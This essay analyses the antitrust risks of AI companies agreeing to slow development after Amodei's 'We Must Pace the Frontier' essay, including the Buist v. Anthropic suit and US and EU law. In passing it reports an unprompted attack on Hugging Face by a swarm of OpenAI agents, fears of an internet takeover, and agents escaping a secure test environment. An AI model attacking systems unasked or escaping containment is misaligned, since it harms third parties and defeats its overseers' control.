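On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

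The essay proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the US government could stay out of the companies' discussions as long as it granted "a narrow waiver" covering some of them. In the third step, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

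Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's ‘Blip 3.0’* that by that night the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind had publicly said yes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed two days earlier. According to Huamani, OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start providing that kind of assurance.

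The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in northern California six days later. They live in Florida and California and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The companies did not immediately comment, Huamani reported. The court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), and it does not appear to have ruled on the merits since.

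### What the executives agreed to

Rivals can make an agreement in public and without writing it down. The subscribers' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit*, in which each film distributor joined a plan knowing that it called for concerted action. The AI executives could likewise see the proposal and one another's replies. But the distributors received precise terms and then imposed them on cinemas, whereas Amodei's essay set no maximum rate of progress and did not name a model to delay. Executives who said they favoured slowing down did not thereby agree to a specific limit.

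Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption is the most useful one for the subscribers because they can present it as a decision to act with rivals before getting legal protection. He may equally have meant that OpenAI would start giving the public more confidence in its own systems. OpenAI's internal messages might show which he meant, but the subscribers can't demand them unless their complaint first makes an agreement plausible.

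The Hugging Face attack and the faster pace of AI research also gave the executives a common reason to worry, and may have led them to the same opinion, much as the 2022 slump led the memory makers to the same view of demand. A shared worry doesn't explain why they all replied on the same day, but a widely read essay does. The July statement partly supports both sides. If competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing alone, a general slowdown would suggest an agreement. However, the statement's signatories were employees asking for government help, and they promised nothing for their companies.

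### Whether anyone slowed down

Six days was too short for release dates to reveal a slowdown, so these subscribers had no later period to compare with a baseline. The graphics card buyers' first complaint failed because it lacked the baseline itself. The subscribers don't strictly need evidence of a slowdown to prove a violation, because the Supreme Court held in 1913 that the Sherman Act forbids the conspiracy itself, even if nobody has yet acted on it. But a judge will find it much harder to infer an agreement from general statements if the companies carried on as before.

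Later evidence is mixed and mostly has innocent explanations. In late September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, which is a good reason to pause whatever rivals do. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "everything is happening faster" and that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei described its further steps as voluntary and unilateral. The essay suggests that the industry had not slowed much, but it is weak evidence in the defendant's favour because the defendant's chief executive wrote it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

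The companies might instead slow down tacitly, each continuing only while the others did, but such restraint would probably be fragile. In a hypothetical example, each company earns 10 per period while they race and 12 while they all hold back, because they spend less on training. A company that secretly races ahead earns 20 for one period. If its profit then falls to 10 because the others start racing again, a discount factor of at least 0.8 deters it. But if its head start lets it keep earning 13, no discount factor is high enough to deter it, because it would earn more than 12 in every period. AI that helps to build its successor makes a lasting head start more likely.

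Rivals also can't easily see how fast a company is training its next model. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and such verification would help with the monitoring problem that Stigler described. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they could also accidentally pass secret plans between them. They could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each company had met its safety commitments and keeping its schedule and test results confidential from rivals.

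### Condemned outright or weighed against its benefits

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the court must decide which legal standard applies. US courts condemn price fixing and simple limits on output under the per se rule, without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Governments have challenged agreements to hold back technology before. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The carmakers allegedly kept cleaner, safer cars from the public, whereas the AI companies say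 a slowdown would give the public time to avoid a dangerous product.

That distinction might persuade a legislature, but the companies would struggle to use it in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful and left such arguments to Congress. An agreed limit on the pace of AI development would have much the same problem, because its purpose would be to stop competition from making companies move too fast.

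Safety cooperation that leaves each company free to compete is easier to defend. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A common safety test could help customers compare models. But companies can misuse safety standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the liability of a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code.

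| What the companies do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One delays its own model | Lawful | Lawful |
| One publicly offers to delay its model if named rivals do the same | Possibly an invitation to collude, even if nobody accepts | Normally lawful, but riskier once rivals reply |
| Rivals adopt the same independent safety test, and each keeps its own schedule | Probably lawful if the test is open and unbiased | Probably lawful on similar conditions |
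| Rivals agree on a maximum pace of improvement | A court might condemn it outright, or weigh it but refuse to count safety | Probably a restriction by object |

In the EU, companies can still justify such a restriction under Article 101(3). They must show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. AI companies would have to argue that slowing down improves technical progress by making it safer. That is a reasonable argument, but they would need good evidence of how much each month of delay would improve safety.

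Anthropic committed itself to evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked the government to help with the rest, so his essay did not make the kind of conditional offer that Valassis made to News America. But his statement that a coordinated strategy would give the companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" could still hurt them, because a cartel also protects every member's position.

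*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leader gains the most if every company keeps its position. Companies could also save money by training fewer models. One that spends $5 billion on a new model every six months would save $5 billion a year by training one annually instead, and it needn't lose customers if its rivals did the same. The companies would profit from this even if their models were perfectly safe, so profit alone can't show whether their concern about safety is sincere, and even sincere concern wouldn't make an agreement lawful.

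### What the subscribers may have lost

A buyer who pays the same price for a worse product can suffer an antitrust injury, but the subscribers would need to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been. If a model worth an extra $5 a month to each user arrived three months late, each user would lose $15, and a million users could recover $45 million after the court trebled their damages. But economists would have to guess when the model would otherwise have arrived, and the delay might make it safer and therefore more valuable. Probably no one suffered a measurable loss between the essay and the lawsuit.

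The subscribers need only show a threatened loss to obtain an injunction, so an order against future coordination is a more realistic aim than damages. A judge could easily order the companies not to agree on a pace. Ordering each company to develop AI as fast as it would alone would raise Turner's objection, because no manager would know how to obey.

### Asking the government for permission

Competitors may jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against their trucking rivals. The second step in Amodei's essay therefore looks well protected, so far as it asks for government support. The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

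This protection does not allow companies to restrain competition while they wait for the government to respond. In 1990 the Court ruled that a group of Washington lawyers could lobby the city for higher fees for court-appointed cases, but that their boycott of those cases until the city raised the fees was illegal. By the same reasoning, the AI companies may jointly ask the government to limit the pace of development, but may not agree among themselves to slow down before it acts.

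As for the "waiver," the Department of Justice can issue a business review letter stating that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like these subscribers. Full protection from private suits generally requires a statute.

American officials have mostly been hostile to the idea. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Ferguson, speaking personally, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption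 that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for new rivals to enter, which costly safety rules can do even if they are justified.

The White House preferred to let AI companies press ahead and police themselves, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Common audits leave each company free to choose its own pace, so they carry much less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. But signing an accord with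 a president does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' encouragement could not legalise an oil industry price-fixing scheme without authority from Congress.

Some officials were more open to safety cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU's antitrust chief raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies but saw competition as a way to reduce risk. Competition can reduce risk when customers can recognise an unsafe product and switch to another. It works less well when the victims are not customers, as in the Hugging Face attack, because a company that neglects safety may not lose sales. Regulation can address that problem without leaving the pace of development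 to the companies.

### An exemption, guidance or existing law

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could deal with legitimate cooperation but wanted the agencies to reply promptly to companies that seek their views. That expert also warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies offset harm to competition with benefits of a different kind. At least one accepted that explicit coordination might need an exemption or guidance, because otherwise "we risk a slippery slope".

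Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. For example, rivals that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages instead of treble damages, and courts judge the venture under the rule of reason. The Defense Production Act goes further and gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Using it for AI would require an administration that wanted such an agreement, and the current one has shown little interest in a joint slowdown.

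In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they too propose a way to structure safety talks. So even strong critics of an exemption don't necessarily want AI companies to stop discussing safety with one another.

US agencies do not appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI safety cooperation as of early December 2026. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024, and the inquiry they opened in February 2026 may lead to new ones. The closest existing guidance may be their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By that reasoning, an AI company could tell a competitor how its agents had escaped a test environment, but could not safely share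 when it planned to release its next model.

Guidance of this kind would probably be enough for sharing warnings and developing common tests, but it would not be enough for a joint limit on the pace of development, which private plaintiffs could still challenge. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and limit how far AI companies can automate the development of successor systems. If Congress set such a limit, companies could obey it without agreeing among themselves, and it would also bind rivals that wanted to move faster. Congress would still have to make sure that newcomers could afford to comply.
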